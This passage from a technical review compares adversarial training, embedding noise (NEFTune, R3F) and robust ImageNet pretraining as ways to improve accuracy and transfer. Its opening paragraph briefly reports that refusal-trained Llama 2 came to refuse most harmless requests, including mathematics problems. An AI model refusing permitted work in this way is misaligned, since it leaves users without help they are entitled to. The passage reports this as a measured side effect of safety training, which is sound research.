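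The perturbations may not be the main cause. Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too much, and the latent-trained Llama 2's score on harmless requests fell from 78% to 13%. A model that declines to answer mathematics problems will do badly on GSM8K even if it could solve them. Separating the two effects would require training the same model on the same refusals without perturbations, and Le and colleagues did not report such a run.

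Their own method suggests that the training data matter a great deal. It also uses latent perturbations, but trains the model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality, such as one about choosing words with care. Neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 gained on MMLU or GSM8K. Llama 2 kept its scores almost exactly, and Llama 3 lost less than two points on each. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) reports similarly small losses from training on personality statements. Training was stopped at step 30 because the model's general performance then began to decline.

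One paper, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), reports slight gains on general tasks. It attributes them to the harmless instructions in the training data, which gave the model more practice at following instructions. More recent work still concentrates on robustness. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the examples on which attacks do the most damage. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training with larger embedding perturbations tightens a bound on the error under attacks on the input. Neither result concerns accuracy on unaltered text.

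The gain reported in 2019 has therefore not carried over to current uses of adversarial training on language models. These safety experiments do not test whether FreeLB would still help a current model learn a classification task from 2,500 examples. The older results suggest any gain would be small, because the improvement had already shrunk with ALBERT, with multi-task training and with ensembles.

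Some recent gains on ordinary prompts come from non-adversarial perturbations. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on heavily altered instructions tended to do better even on unaltered test instructions. NEFTune, an earlier method, adds random noise to the embeddings.

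## Do adversarially pretrained image models transfer better to new tasks?

In transfer learning, people often take a network trained on ImageNet and reuse most of its weights for a new task with fewer images, such as telling aircraft models apart. In 2020, two groups found that adversarially trained networks often transfer better than ordinarily trained ones, even when the fine-tuning is ordinary and only clean accuracy counts. This was surprising because adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and among ordinarily trained networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better.

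### Twelve target datasets

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained four convolutional networks on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. They trained each both ordinarily and adversarially, using three-step PGD with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. A budget of 3, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by about two brightness levels.

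They transferred each network in two ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they froze the weights and trained only a new last layer, a linear classifier on the existing features. In full-network transfer, they updated all the weights. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs, using the best network and budget for each entry.

| Target dataset | Training images | Fixed, ordinary | Fixed, adversarial | Full, ordinary | Full, adversarial |
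|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Cars | 8,144 | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 75,750 | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 56.0% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 65.0% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,030 | 90.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 95.7% |
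| Birdsnap (birds) | 32,677 | 48.4% | 50.8% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 15,420 | 82.9% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| Flowers | 2,040 | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 3,680 | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 3,760 | 70.3% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 77.1% |

With fixed features, adversarial pretraining was ahead on every dataset, though the margin varied widely. With full-network transfer, the largest gain was three points, and the differences on cars, aircraft, flowers and pets were too small to distinguish from chance. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) objected that many of the gains were below half a point, and considered the gain of 0.3 to 0.5 points in detecting objects on COCO, another image dataset, close to the margin of error.

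### Image resolution and the best budget

The best budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other datasets. These are fixed-feature accuracies for two of the networks:

| Network and target | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 85.4% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, Food | 65.5% | 65.4% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
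| Widest network, CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 89.9% | 91.8% | 93.7% | 95.5% |
| Widest network, Food | 65.0% | 69.3% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 60.5% |

Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference between datasets. A network trained to ignore changes of size ε in the L2 norm cannot use a detail smaller than ε to separate two classes. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so the researchers had to enlarge them to seven times that width for these networks. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, so a difference in that pixel becomes about seven times as large in the L2 norm. The enlarged images also lack the fine detail that a robust network would ignore.

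To test this, they blurred the images in all twelve datasets by shrinking them to 32 pixels and enlarging them again. On the blurred food photographs, adversarial pretraining with a budget of 3 raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.5% to 46.5%, whereas on the sharp ones it lowered accuracy by almost seven points. On pets, it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 69.4% with blurred photographs and lowered it from 90.9% to 82.5% with sharp ones. Much of the large gain on CIFAR therefore probably comes from its images being blurred.

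The results for the widest network are harder to explain. A budget of 0.01 shifts each value by less than a hundredth of a brightness level, but it raised accuracy by ten points on CIFAR-10 and four on Food. At the same budget, ResNet-50 gained 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on Food, and the network of intermediate width lost accuracy on both. Perturbations this small probably did not make the widest network robust, so the ordinarily trained version may have been an unusually poor starting point for some other reason. This matters because the widest network produced the best adversarial result with fixed features on all twelve datasets. With ResNet-50, even the best budget added only 0.5 points on Food and 0.1 on SUN397.

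### Fewer target images

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of target images. They mainly compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which had 76.1% ImageNet accuracy, with one trained using 20-step PGD at an L2 budget of 3, which had 57.9%. They fine-tuned the last layer and the last three blocks of each network on random subsets of six datasets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy adversarial pretraining added on four of the datasets. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

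| Target images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 14.4 | 17.5 |
| 400 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 24.7 | 19.2 |
| 1,600 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| 6,400 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 25,600 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The gain was largest with a few hundred to a few thousand images. With 100 images for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, both networks had accuracy below 9%. With all the images, the gain was below one point on all six datasets, and on four of them a network trained from scratch on the target images beat both pretrained ones.

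Utrera and colleagues also reported that adversarially pretrained networks learn the new task faster. With 3,200 target images, these networks were more accurate than ordinarily pretrained ones on every dataset after 11 passes through the data, and still were after 21. But they also finished with higher accuracy, for example 85.6% against 74.3% on house numbers, so the early lead may simply reflect better features. All six datasets contain small images that the researchers enlarged, and Salman and colleagues found the largest gains on enlarged images.

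### Why a less accurate network can be a better start

ImageNet accuracy measures how well a network separates 1,000 particular classes, and transfer discards the layer that makes the final classification. Fine details of fur help to separate the many dog breeds in ImageNet but are no use for reading a house number. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, found results that fit this account. With ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 3, adversarial pretraining lowered fixed-feature accuracy from 88.4% to 66.3% on dog breeds, where the photographs came from ImageNet itself, and raised it from 50.5% to 76.9% on house numbers.

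They found that the gain grew with the distance between the source and target datasets. In the ImageNet experiments, distance is hard to separate from resolution, because the distant targets were also the ones with small images. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 avoids this problem because its images are small too. Adversarial pretraining on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on the similar CIFAR-10 and raised it by 15 points on house numbers, so distance seems to matter even when resolution is constant.

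ImageNet accuracy still matters among equally robust networks. Salman and colleagues adversarially trained six other architectures with a budget of 3, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on CIFAR-10 after full-network transfer. They concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, but adversarial training gives up some accuracy to gain robustness.

Terzi and colleagues argued that an ordinary network's features leave out what the source task does not need, while an adversarially trained network's features keep enough to reconstruct the input image approximately. When they trained little more than the last layer of their CIFAR-100 networks, accuracy on house numbers was 55.6% with ordinary pretraining and 70.6% with adversarial pretraining. When they also adjusted the normalization layers throughout the network, accuracy rose to 91.1% and 91.3%. This suggests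 that the ordinary network's earlier layers still carried information about digits, but its final features did not present it in a form that a linear layer could use. This also helps explain why the gains from adversarial pretraining shrink in full-network transfer.

Adversarial pretraining may improve transfer by making networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, which may be less useful than shape in a new dataset. Utrera and colleagues tested their networks on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in photographs but replaces the textures with those of paintings. The adversarially trained network classified 20.1% of the images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary one. Reliance on shape may not be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues found that adversarially pretrained networks transferred better than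 networks trained on Stylized ImageNet on every target they compared. However, training on stylized images may also have left those networks less familiar with ordinary photographs.

Utrera and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training image affects a given prediction. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image in 78.6% of cases with adversarial pretraining and 55.1% with ordinary pretraining, although the two networks' accuracies differed by only about four points. The adversarially pretrained network evidently groups images by human categories more consistently, but this result doesn't explain how adversarial training produces these better features.

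In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that adversarial pretraining can help in a simple linear model by reducing the influence of noisy source tasks. Each of the many source tasks has two classes, centred at μ and −μ. The value of μ differs between tasks but always lies in a low-dimensional subspace that the target task shares. The learner fits a classifier β of length at most 1 to each source task, then estimates the subspace from the main directions of these classifiers.

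Let u be the average of input times label in one task's sample. Adversarial training drops weak signals, as in the one-feature model of Min and colleagues, so the classifier β has length 1 if u is longer than the budget ε and is zero otherwise. Suppose sampling noise adds a random vector of length 0.5 to every u. A task whose μ has length 2 then has a u of length about 2.06 that points in nearly the right direction. A task whose μ has length 0.1 has a u of length about 0.51 that is almost entirely noise. Ordinary training gives both tasks a classifier of length 1, so the noisy classifier distorts the estimated subspace as much as the good one improves it. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 sets the noisy classifier to zero and keeps the good one.

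Deng and colleagues showed that adversarial training brings no gain when all the source tasks have equally strong signals, since there is nothing to filter out. The benefit in this model doesn't depend on worst-case perturbations, because L2 weight decay would also shrink the classifiers of weak tasks relative to those of strong tasks, although it would not set them to zero.

### Comparisons with other regularizers

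Deciding between the robustness and generic-regularization explanations would require pretraining networks with other regularizers at strengths tuned for transfer, which neither group did. Salman and colleagues used the same weight decay in all their pretraining runs, and the only alternative to adversarial training they tried was Stylized ImageNet.

Utrera and colleagues also pretrained a network on images with Gaussian noise. It transferred better than the ordinary network on all six datasets, but not as well as the adversarially trained ones. Among the latter, one-step PGD did almost as well as 20 steps. They limited both the noise and the attacks to an L2 length of 3, but the noise lowered ImageNet accuracy by only about two points, to 74.0%, while adversarial training lowered it by 18. The noise was therefore a much weaker intervention, and stronger noise might have closed more of the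 gap in transfer. Still, the result shows that some of the gain is available without an adversary.

Pretraining on blurred photographs would be another useful control. If adversarial pretraining helps on CIFAR mainly because the network stops relying on fine detail, blurring the ImageNet images might help as much with a fraction of the computation. Utrera and colleagues blurred only the target images, not the pretraining images. On versions of Caltech-101 reduced to 32 pixels, accuracy was 83.7% with adversarial pretraining and 79.1% with ordinary pretraining.

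### Replications and larger models

Deng and colleagues repeated the fixed-feature experiment on CIFAR-10 and found a gain whether they pretrained on all of ImageNet or a tenth of it. Utrera and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), an ImageNet network adversarially trained with a max-norm budget of 5 levels had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than an ordinary one. They suggested that an L2 budget works better. But Salman and colleagues also found gains on both datasets with max-norm budgets of 4 and 8 levels, so the choice of norm can't be the full explanation. The 2019 network was trained with FreeAT, the shortcut that updates the weights after every pass, and this may have given it poorer features.

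More recent work uses vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and much larger pretraining sets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, some of them vision transformers, on six small datasets. Adversarial pretraining worked best when computation for fine-tuning was limited. With enough computation, ordinary supervised pretraining did best, and adversarial pretraining gave limited gains in larger networks. However, the fine-tuning was also adversarial, and the scores combine results on clean and perturbed images, so this is only indirect evidence about clean accuracy.

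In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision transformer adversarially on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned images from the internet. Like OpenAI's CLIP, the model learns to match images with captions and can then classify images from class names alone. It scored higher than the higher-resolution version of CLIP on car models (91.7% against 79.4%), but lower on ImageNet (74.8% against 76.6%) and satellite images (37.8% against 61.4%). The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, because the new model was larger and learned from different images and captions.

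They also ran a close version of the 2020 experiments at this scale. They connected each image model to a language model and trained the combination normally to answer questions about pictures. The adversarially pretrained version scored slightly lower on all seven benchmarks when both image models used the same resolution, for example 75.9 against 76.6 on VQAv2, a standard question-answering test. It was far more robust, but its clean accuracy was no higher, even with the larger image model.

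Theory published in October 2026 also predicts that robustness transfers more reliably than accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. Adversarial pretraining makes these models robust on unseen tasks, even when the examples are clean, but it can lower their clean accuracy on those tasks no matter how much data they have.

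## Would random noise do as well?

When Miyato and colleagues compared random noise with adversarial perturbations on fully labeled images, noise gave between two-fifths and five-sixths of the adversarial gain. There is a closer test on fine-tuned language models, in which one group removed the adversarial component from an adversarial method and kept almost everything else.

### SMART without the adversary

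SMART penalizes a model for changing its prediction under the worst small perturbation of the embeddings. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept this penalty but drew the perturbation at random. Their method, R3F, minimizes

L(θ) + λ · [ KL(p(x), p(x + z)) + KL(p(x + z), p(x)) ]

Here x stands for the embeddings of a text, p(x) for the model's label probabilities and z for the noise. Each coordinate of z comes from either a normal distribution with standard deviation σ or a uniform distribution between −σ and σ. The value of σ is 0.00001, the same as SMART's max-norm budget, so the uniform noise stays within the region that SMART searches. A variant called R4F also rescales the weights of the final classifier so that it can't amplify changes in the features it receives.

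R3F needs less computation than SMART and FreeLB because it doesn't search for a perturbation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, then by the R3F paper's count an ordinary update is equivalent to three forward passes and an R3F update to four. A SMART or FreeLB update is equivalent to six with one search step and twelve with three.

The table shows scores for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets. The FreeLB and SMART scores come from the papers that introduced those methods. The ordinary and R3F medians are over ten random seeds.

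| Task | Ordinary, median | FreeLB | SMART | R3F, best of ten | R3F, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 87.4 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| CoLA | 68.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| SST-2 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| MNLI | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

R3F's best run beats FreeLB in every row, but the FreeLB scores are medians over five seeds. When medians are compared, R3F is ahead on RTE and MNLI and behind on CoLA and SST-2. SMART has a clear lead only on RTE, where its 3.6-point advantage amounts to ten answers. Aghajanyan and colleagues also ran SMART themselves on three tasks, with ten seeds each, and R3F had the higher median and best score on all three. On this evidence, the adversarial search added little to the penalty, except perhaps on RTE, the smallest of these datasets.

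Better ordinary training might also have produced some of the gain that FreeLB and SMART showed over older baselines. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained their ordinary baseline for longer than usual and used a known correction to the optimizer. These two changes alone raised the median from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA and from 84.4 to 89.1 on MRPC.

It is also unclear how much the noise contributes to R3F. For small perturbations, the penalty grows with the square of their size, and the square of 0.00001 is one ten-billionth. Training also used dropout at a rate of 10%. If the two forward passes drop different units, their predictions probably differ far more because of dropout than because of z, so the penalty mainly trains the model to give consistent answers when different units are missing. A run with the penalty but without noise would show how much the noise matters, but Aghajanyan and colleagues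 did not report one. Dropout is random too, so even if it explains R3F's result, that result would still count against the need for an adversary.

Because R3F needs little compute, the researchers could also try it on summarization, measuring word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-1). The score rose from 39.3 to 40.5 on news headlines and from 24.2 to 30.3 on Reddit posts, but only from 44.2 to 44.4 on longer news summaries. They did not train an adversarial model on these tasks.

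### Representational collapse

Aghajanyan and colleagues attributed the gains to less representational collapse, their name for the loss of generally useful pretrained features during fine-tuning, which can discard whatever the current task doesn't need.

To measure this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it and trained a linear layer on its features for each of six other GLUE tasks. For each task, either R3F or R4F gave the best features, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. They also fine-tuned models on several tasks in sequence and, after each one, checked how well the features worked for the first task. Performance fell as tasks were added with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their method.

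The penalty is only indirectly connected to this effect. R3F compares two predictions of the current model and does not use the pretrained model. A model could have a very low penalty after losing most of its original features, as long as its predictions were stable.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, penalized the loss of pretrained features directly and used R3F as a baseline. They fine-tuned BERT-large on 13 tasks, capping most of the larger datasets at 10,000 training examples. R3F beat ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, tied on two and lost on five. Its average gain was 1.4 points, but only 0.2 without SciTail, a dataset of science questions on which ordinary fine-tuning did unusually badly.

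They also repeated the frozen-feature test with eight different starting tasks. R3F's features averaged 38.5 on the remaining tasks, slightly below the 39.4 of ordinary fine-tuning, so the protection against collapse did not carry over to their setup. But when data were scarce (250, 500 or 1,000 examples), R3F had a better average rank among seven methods than ordinary fine-tuning at each size.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues had their own method to promote and used one learning rate for everything, which may not have suited R3F. Another of their baselines added Gaussian noise of size 0.00001 to the embeddings and kept the ordinary loss, without R3F's penalty. It beat R3F on 11 of the 13 tasks, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 points on RTE and 3.9 on MRPC. Noise that small should hardly affect training by itself, so differences of three or four points on these small datasets may come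 from chance or from other training details.

### NEFTune

Instruction tuning turns a language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example requests and answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings during this stage:

x′ = x + ( α / √(L·d) ) · u

Here x holds the embeddings of a text with L tokens (words or pieces of words) and d numbers per token. The vector u contains a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, and α sets the strength. The scaling rule comes from the literature on adversarial training, including FreeLB, and keeps the length of the noise vector near α/√3 however long the text is. For 100 tokens in Llama 2 7B, where d is 4,096, an α of 5 moves each coordinate by at most 0.008 and gives a noise vector of length 2.9. The method uses the ordinary loss and needs no second pass, so it adds almost no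 computation.

Jain and colleagues mainly used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each request with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with average answer lengths in characters:

| Training data | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, NEFTune | Length in training data | Length, ordinary | Length, NEFTune |
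|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 270 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 1,356 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,277 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 649 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

Accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed about the same. NEFTune therefore seems to change how a model answers more than its stored knowledge.

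Jain and colleagues suggested that noise stops the model from overfitting to the wording, format and length of the training answers. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on Alpaca, even when measured without noise, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct. Its answers to training requests also shared fewer word sequences with the reference answers. This is what one expects from a regularizer. The answer lengths fit this explanation less well, because noise kept the model from matching the very short training answers in Alpaca but brought its average length closer to that of the training data in Evol-Instruct.

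The gains may be somewhat inflated, because Jain and colleagues trained with three noise levels and reported the one that did best on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as the judge. Answer length is a larger concern, because NEFTune nearly tripled the length of the Alpaca model's answers, and AlpacaEval's judges may favour longer outputs, according to a caution on the leaderboard.

They tested this with LLaMA 1 trained on Alpaca. Its win rate rose from 32.4% with ordinary training to 62.0% with NEFTune, and its NEFTune answers averaged 1,058 characters. Asking the ordinary model for a long and comprehensive response raised its win rate to 48.0%, more than half of the gain, although those answers averaged only 621 characters. Preventing the model from stopping early produced answers of 1,111 characters but a win rate of only 38.6%. That control is weak because a model forced to continue after finishing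 its answer may just add filler.

Human judges also favoured NEFTune, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4. The paper's own authors compared 140 pairs of answers, in random order, from Llama 2 models trained on Alpaca with and without noise. They preferred the NEFTune answer in 88 cases and called 22 ties, so NEFTune won 75% of the decided comparisons. GPT-4 preferred NEFTune in 93% when it judged the same two models directly. The human judges could see which answers were longer.

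One experiment compared NEFTune with FreeLB, using LLaMA 1 trained on Evol-Instruct and ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. NEFTune's random noise gave more than four times the gain of FreeLB's adversarial training, even after the team had tuned FreeLB's settings. But the team did not report the length of FreeLB's answers. If they were shorter than NEFTune's, the gap in win rate may partly reflect answer length.

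### NEFTune at nearly equal answer length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a corrected score that estimates what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. It came out too late for Jain and colleagues to use.

*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) provides the closest substitute. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, after GPT-3.5 had rewritten those answers to improve their style and detail. The resulting models already gave long answers, and adding NEFTune hardly changed the length. The win rates below are much lower because they come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

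| Model | Win rate without and with NEFTune | Answer length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.00%, 7.88% | 1,732, 1,801 | 4.18, 4.28 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.44%, 8.76% | 1,646, 1,582 | 6.09, 5.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.74%, 11.94% | 1,170, 1,199 | 6.00, 6.18 |

The gain for Llama 2 7B amounts to about 15 of the 805 requests, and the other two gains to two or three. Length doesn't explain the larger gain. When Zhao and colleagues let the NEFTune model write longer answers, the average length rose to 2,478 but the win rate fell slightly, to 7.83%. NEFTune may therefore improve answers a little in some way other than lengthening them, but the effect is far smaller than the 35-point gain on the original Alpaca data. Rewriting the training answers helped the 7B model more than noise did, nearly doubling its win rate from 3.16% to 6.00%.

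*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also reports gains that depend on the training data. On the original AlpacaEval, NEFTune raised Llama 2 7B's win rate from 4.4% to 6.2% with one dataset and from 36.2% to 39.8% with another. With LIMA, a set of about 1,000 hand-picked examples, the win rate fell from 33.1% to 30.5%. LIMA's answers are more than twice as long as the long Alpaca answers that Zhao and colleagues selected, so this drop would be expected if NEFTune mostly helps models that have learned to answer too briefly.

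The same study combined NEFTune with a method that trains the model to predict the requests as well as the answers. Adding noise then raised the win rate by 2.7 to 13.3 points with six of seven datasets and again lowered it with LIMA. The average over 18 standard language tasks never changed by more than 1.3 points.

Adding noise to deeper layers has also given small gains. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, added noise to selected hidden layers and penalized disagreement between two noisy passes. Mistral 7B's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks rose from 44.3 to 45.8. This was the best result among several choices of layer and noise level, so some of the gain may come from picking the best result.

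### The case for adversarial directions

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) argue in *Small Data, Big Noise* that random noise is a poor substitute because it almost never points in a harmful direction. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed one, such as the gradient of the loss, is typically about 1/√n.

A sentence of 20 tokens in BERT-base has 20 × 768 = 15,360 embedding coordinates, so the typical cosine between a random perturbation and the gradient is 0.008. A random perturbation therefore changes the loss by less than a hundredth as much as one of the same length along the gradient.

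The argument is correct for perturbations of equal length, but random noise is usually much larger in practice. Cohen and colleagues moved each coordinate by 0.0001, which gives a total length of 0.012 for this sentence. NEFTune's noise at an α of 5 has a length of 2.9, over 200 times as long. Even its component along the gradient is typically about 0.023, nearly twice the length of the whole adversarial perturbation. That component is large enough, but it is equally likely to point in either direction, so the first-order effects cancel on average and leave the weaker penalty on curvature that Bishop derived.

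### Adversarial training on a few hundred examples

Cohen and colleagues used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes most of a pretrained model and trains a small number of parameters. LoRA, for example, keeps each large weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. After a few epochs of ordinary training, their method perturbs the embeddings with FGSM and trains on the perturbed embeddings.

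They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on 500 SQuAD examples and averaged the results of five runs. Exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, was 55.0% with ordinary training, 55.0% with NEFTune and 57.8% with adversarial training. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 69.8, 69.6 and 72.2 respectively. Adversarial training improved both scores and NEFTune's random noise improved neither, although the researchers did not report how much the runs varied.

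On BLESS, where the model classifies the relation between two words, adversarial training's advantage over ordinary training disappeared. With 1,000 training examples, accuracy was 89.81% with ordinary training, 89.83% with adversarial training and 89.08% with NEFTune. Adversarial training did best again in two smaller experiments, one with 77 sentence pairs and the other with 270 Arabic sentences.

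They also trained BERT-base on different fractions of four text-classification datasets. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy adversarial training added to LoRA:

| Share of the training data | Banking77 (77 kinds of bank query) | TREC (question types) | 20 Newsgroups (topics) | IMDB (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
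| 20% | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

On three of the datasets, the gain shrinks with more data, as it would with any regularizer. These experiments had no random-noise control, so they support adversarial training but don't show that the direction of its perturbations matters.

Another result is harder to explain as reduced overfitting. On a small subset of Banking77, adversarial training added 23.6 points to DeBERTa-v3 with LoRA but only 1.3 points with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters, so it should overfit more and gain more from a regularizer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused. Another possibility is that ordinary LoRA had not finished learning 77 classes from so few examples, and that the perturbed inputs sped up training.

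### Noise strength and compute

It is unclear whether the comparison with NEFTune used fair noise strengths. Cohen and colleagues chose the norm and budget for their own method by testing 21 combinations on 1,000 Banking77 examples. With the max norm, accuracy was 67.4% at a budget of 0.00001, 72.9% at 0.0001 and 63.0% at 0.001, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. They later report the same 72.9% for adversarial training on a tenth of Banking77, so they appear to have chosen the budget using the same accuracy scores they present as the result.

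They do not state the noise strength (α) they used for NEFTune or whether they tuned it. Since a tenfold change in budget removed most of their own gain, an untuned α could easily hide a gain that noise would otherwise give. The results on Banking77 also seem sensitive to other details. In another experiment that appears to use the same model, method and number of examples, adversarial training reached only 57.6%.

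The methods also used different amounts of compute. The adversarial method needs an additional forward and backward pass for each batch, which increased LoRA's time per batch from 116 to 163 milliseconds. NEFTune adds almost no time. The methods trained for the same number of updates, so adversarial training used about 40% more computing time. Cohen and colleagues did not report a run in which ordinary training or NEFTune got that extra time. R3F and SMART are better matched in perturbation size, and R3F, which uses random noise, used less compute.

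### Choosing the worst of several rewrites

Cohen and colleagues found embedding perturbations less effective when models had to write their answers, so they asked GPT-5.2 for several altered versions of each training text, with typos and rewording that didn't change the correct answer. At each step, the model trained on the version with the highest loss. The next table compares this method with others on 200 training examples. SQuAD scores are exact match, and scores on TweetQA, a set of questions about tweets, give credit for partly correct answers.

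| Model and task | Ordinary | NEFTune | FreeLB | SMART | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SQuAD | 58.9 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SQuAD | 58.0 | 58.1 | 53.9 | not reported | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TweetQA | 65.5 | 66.9 | not reported | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, TweetQA | 68.1 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 66.7 | 80.8 |

Among the methods that perturb embeddings, NEFTune, which adds random noise, beat the adversarial ones in every case except Llama 2 on TweetQA, where FreeLB scored seven points higher. NEFTune never did worse than ordinary training, while FreeLB and SMART did worse in four of their six results. These results don't show that adversarial directions are generally better than random ones, though the adversarial perturbations may have been the wrong size for these tasks.

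Training on the worst rewrite gave the best result in every row, and with Qwen it beat ordinary training by nearly 15 points. An adversary selected that rewrite, but GPT-5.2 also supplied new and varied training text, which could have helped by itself. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on a randomly chosen rewrite, so the selection might account for all of the gain or none of it. The only random text edits in the comparison came from an older method that swaps, inserts and deletes words, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately used at a low rate.

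### When the direction matters

Random noise penalizes sensitivity in every direction, while an adversarial perturbation mainly penalizes it in the most sensitive one. The difference between them therefore depends on how evenly sensitivity is spread across directions. Suppose the penalty on changed predictions has a curvature of 100 in one embedding direction and 0.1 in each of 10,000 others. The penalty from random noise is proportional to the sum of these curvatures, 1,100, and the sensitive direction contributes 9% of it. If all the curvatures were equal, the two methods would have the same effect once the noise was large enough.

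In the image experiments, virtual adversarial perturbations had their largest advantage over random ones when labels were scarce, which suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters most in that setting. The language results fit this pattern loosely. SMART clearly beat R3F only on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, and adversarial training beat NEFTune on SQuAD with 500 examples. But FreeLB and SMART mostly lost to noise with 200 examples, so a small dataset doesn't guarantee an advantage.

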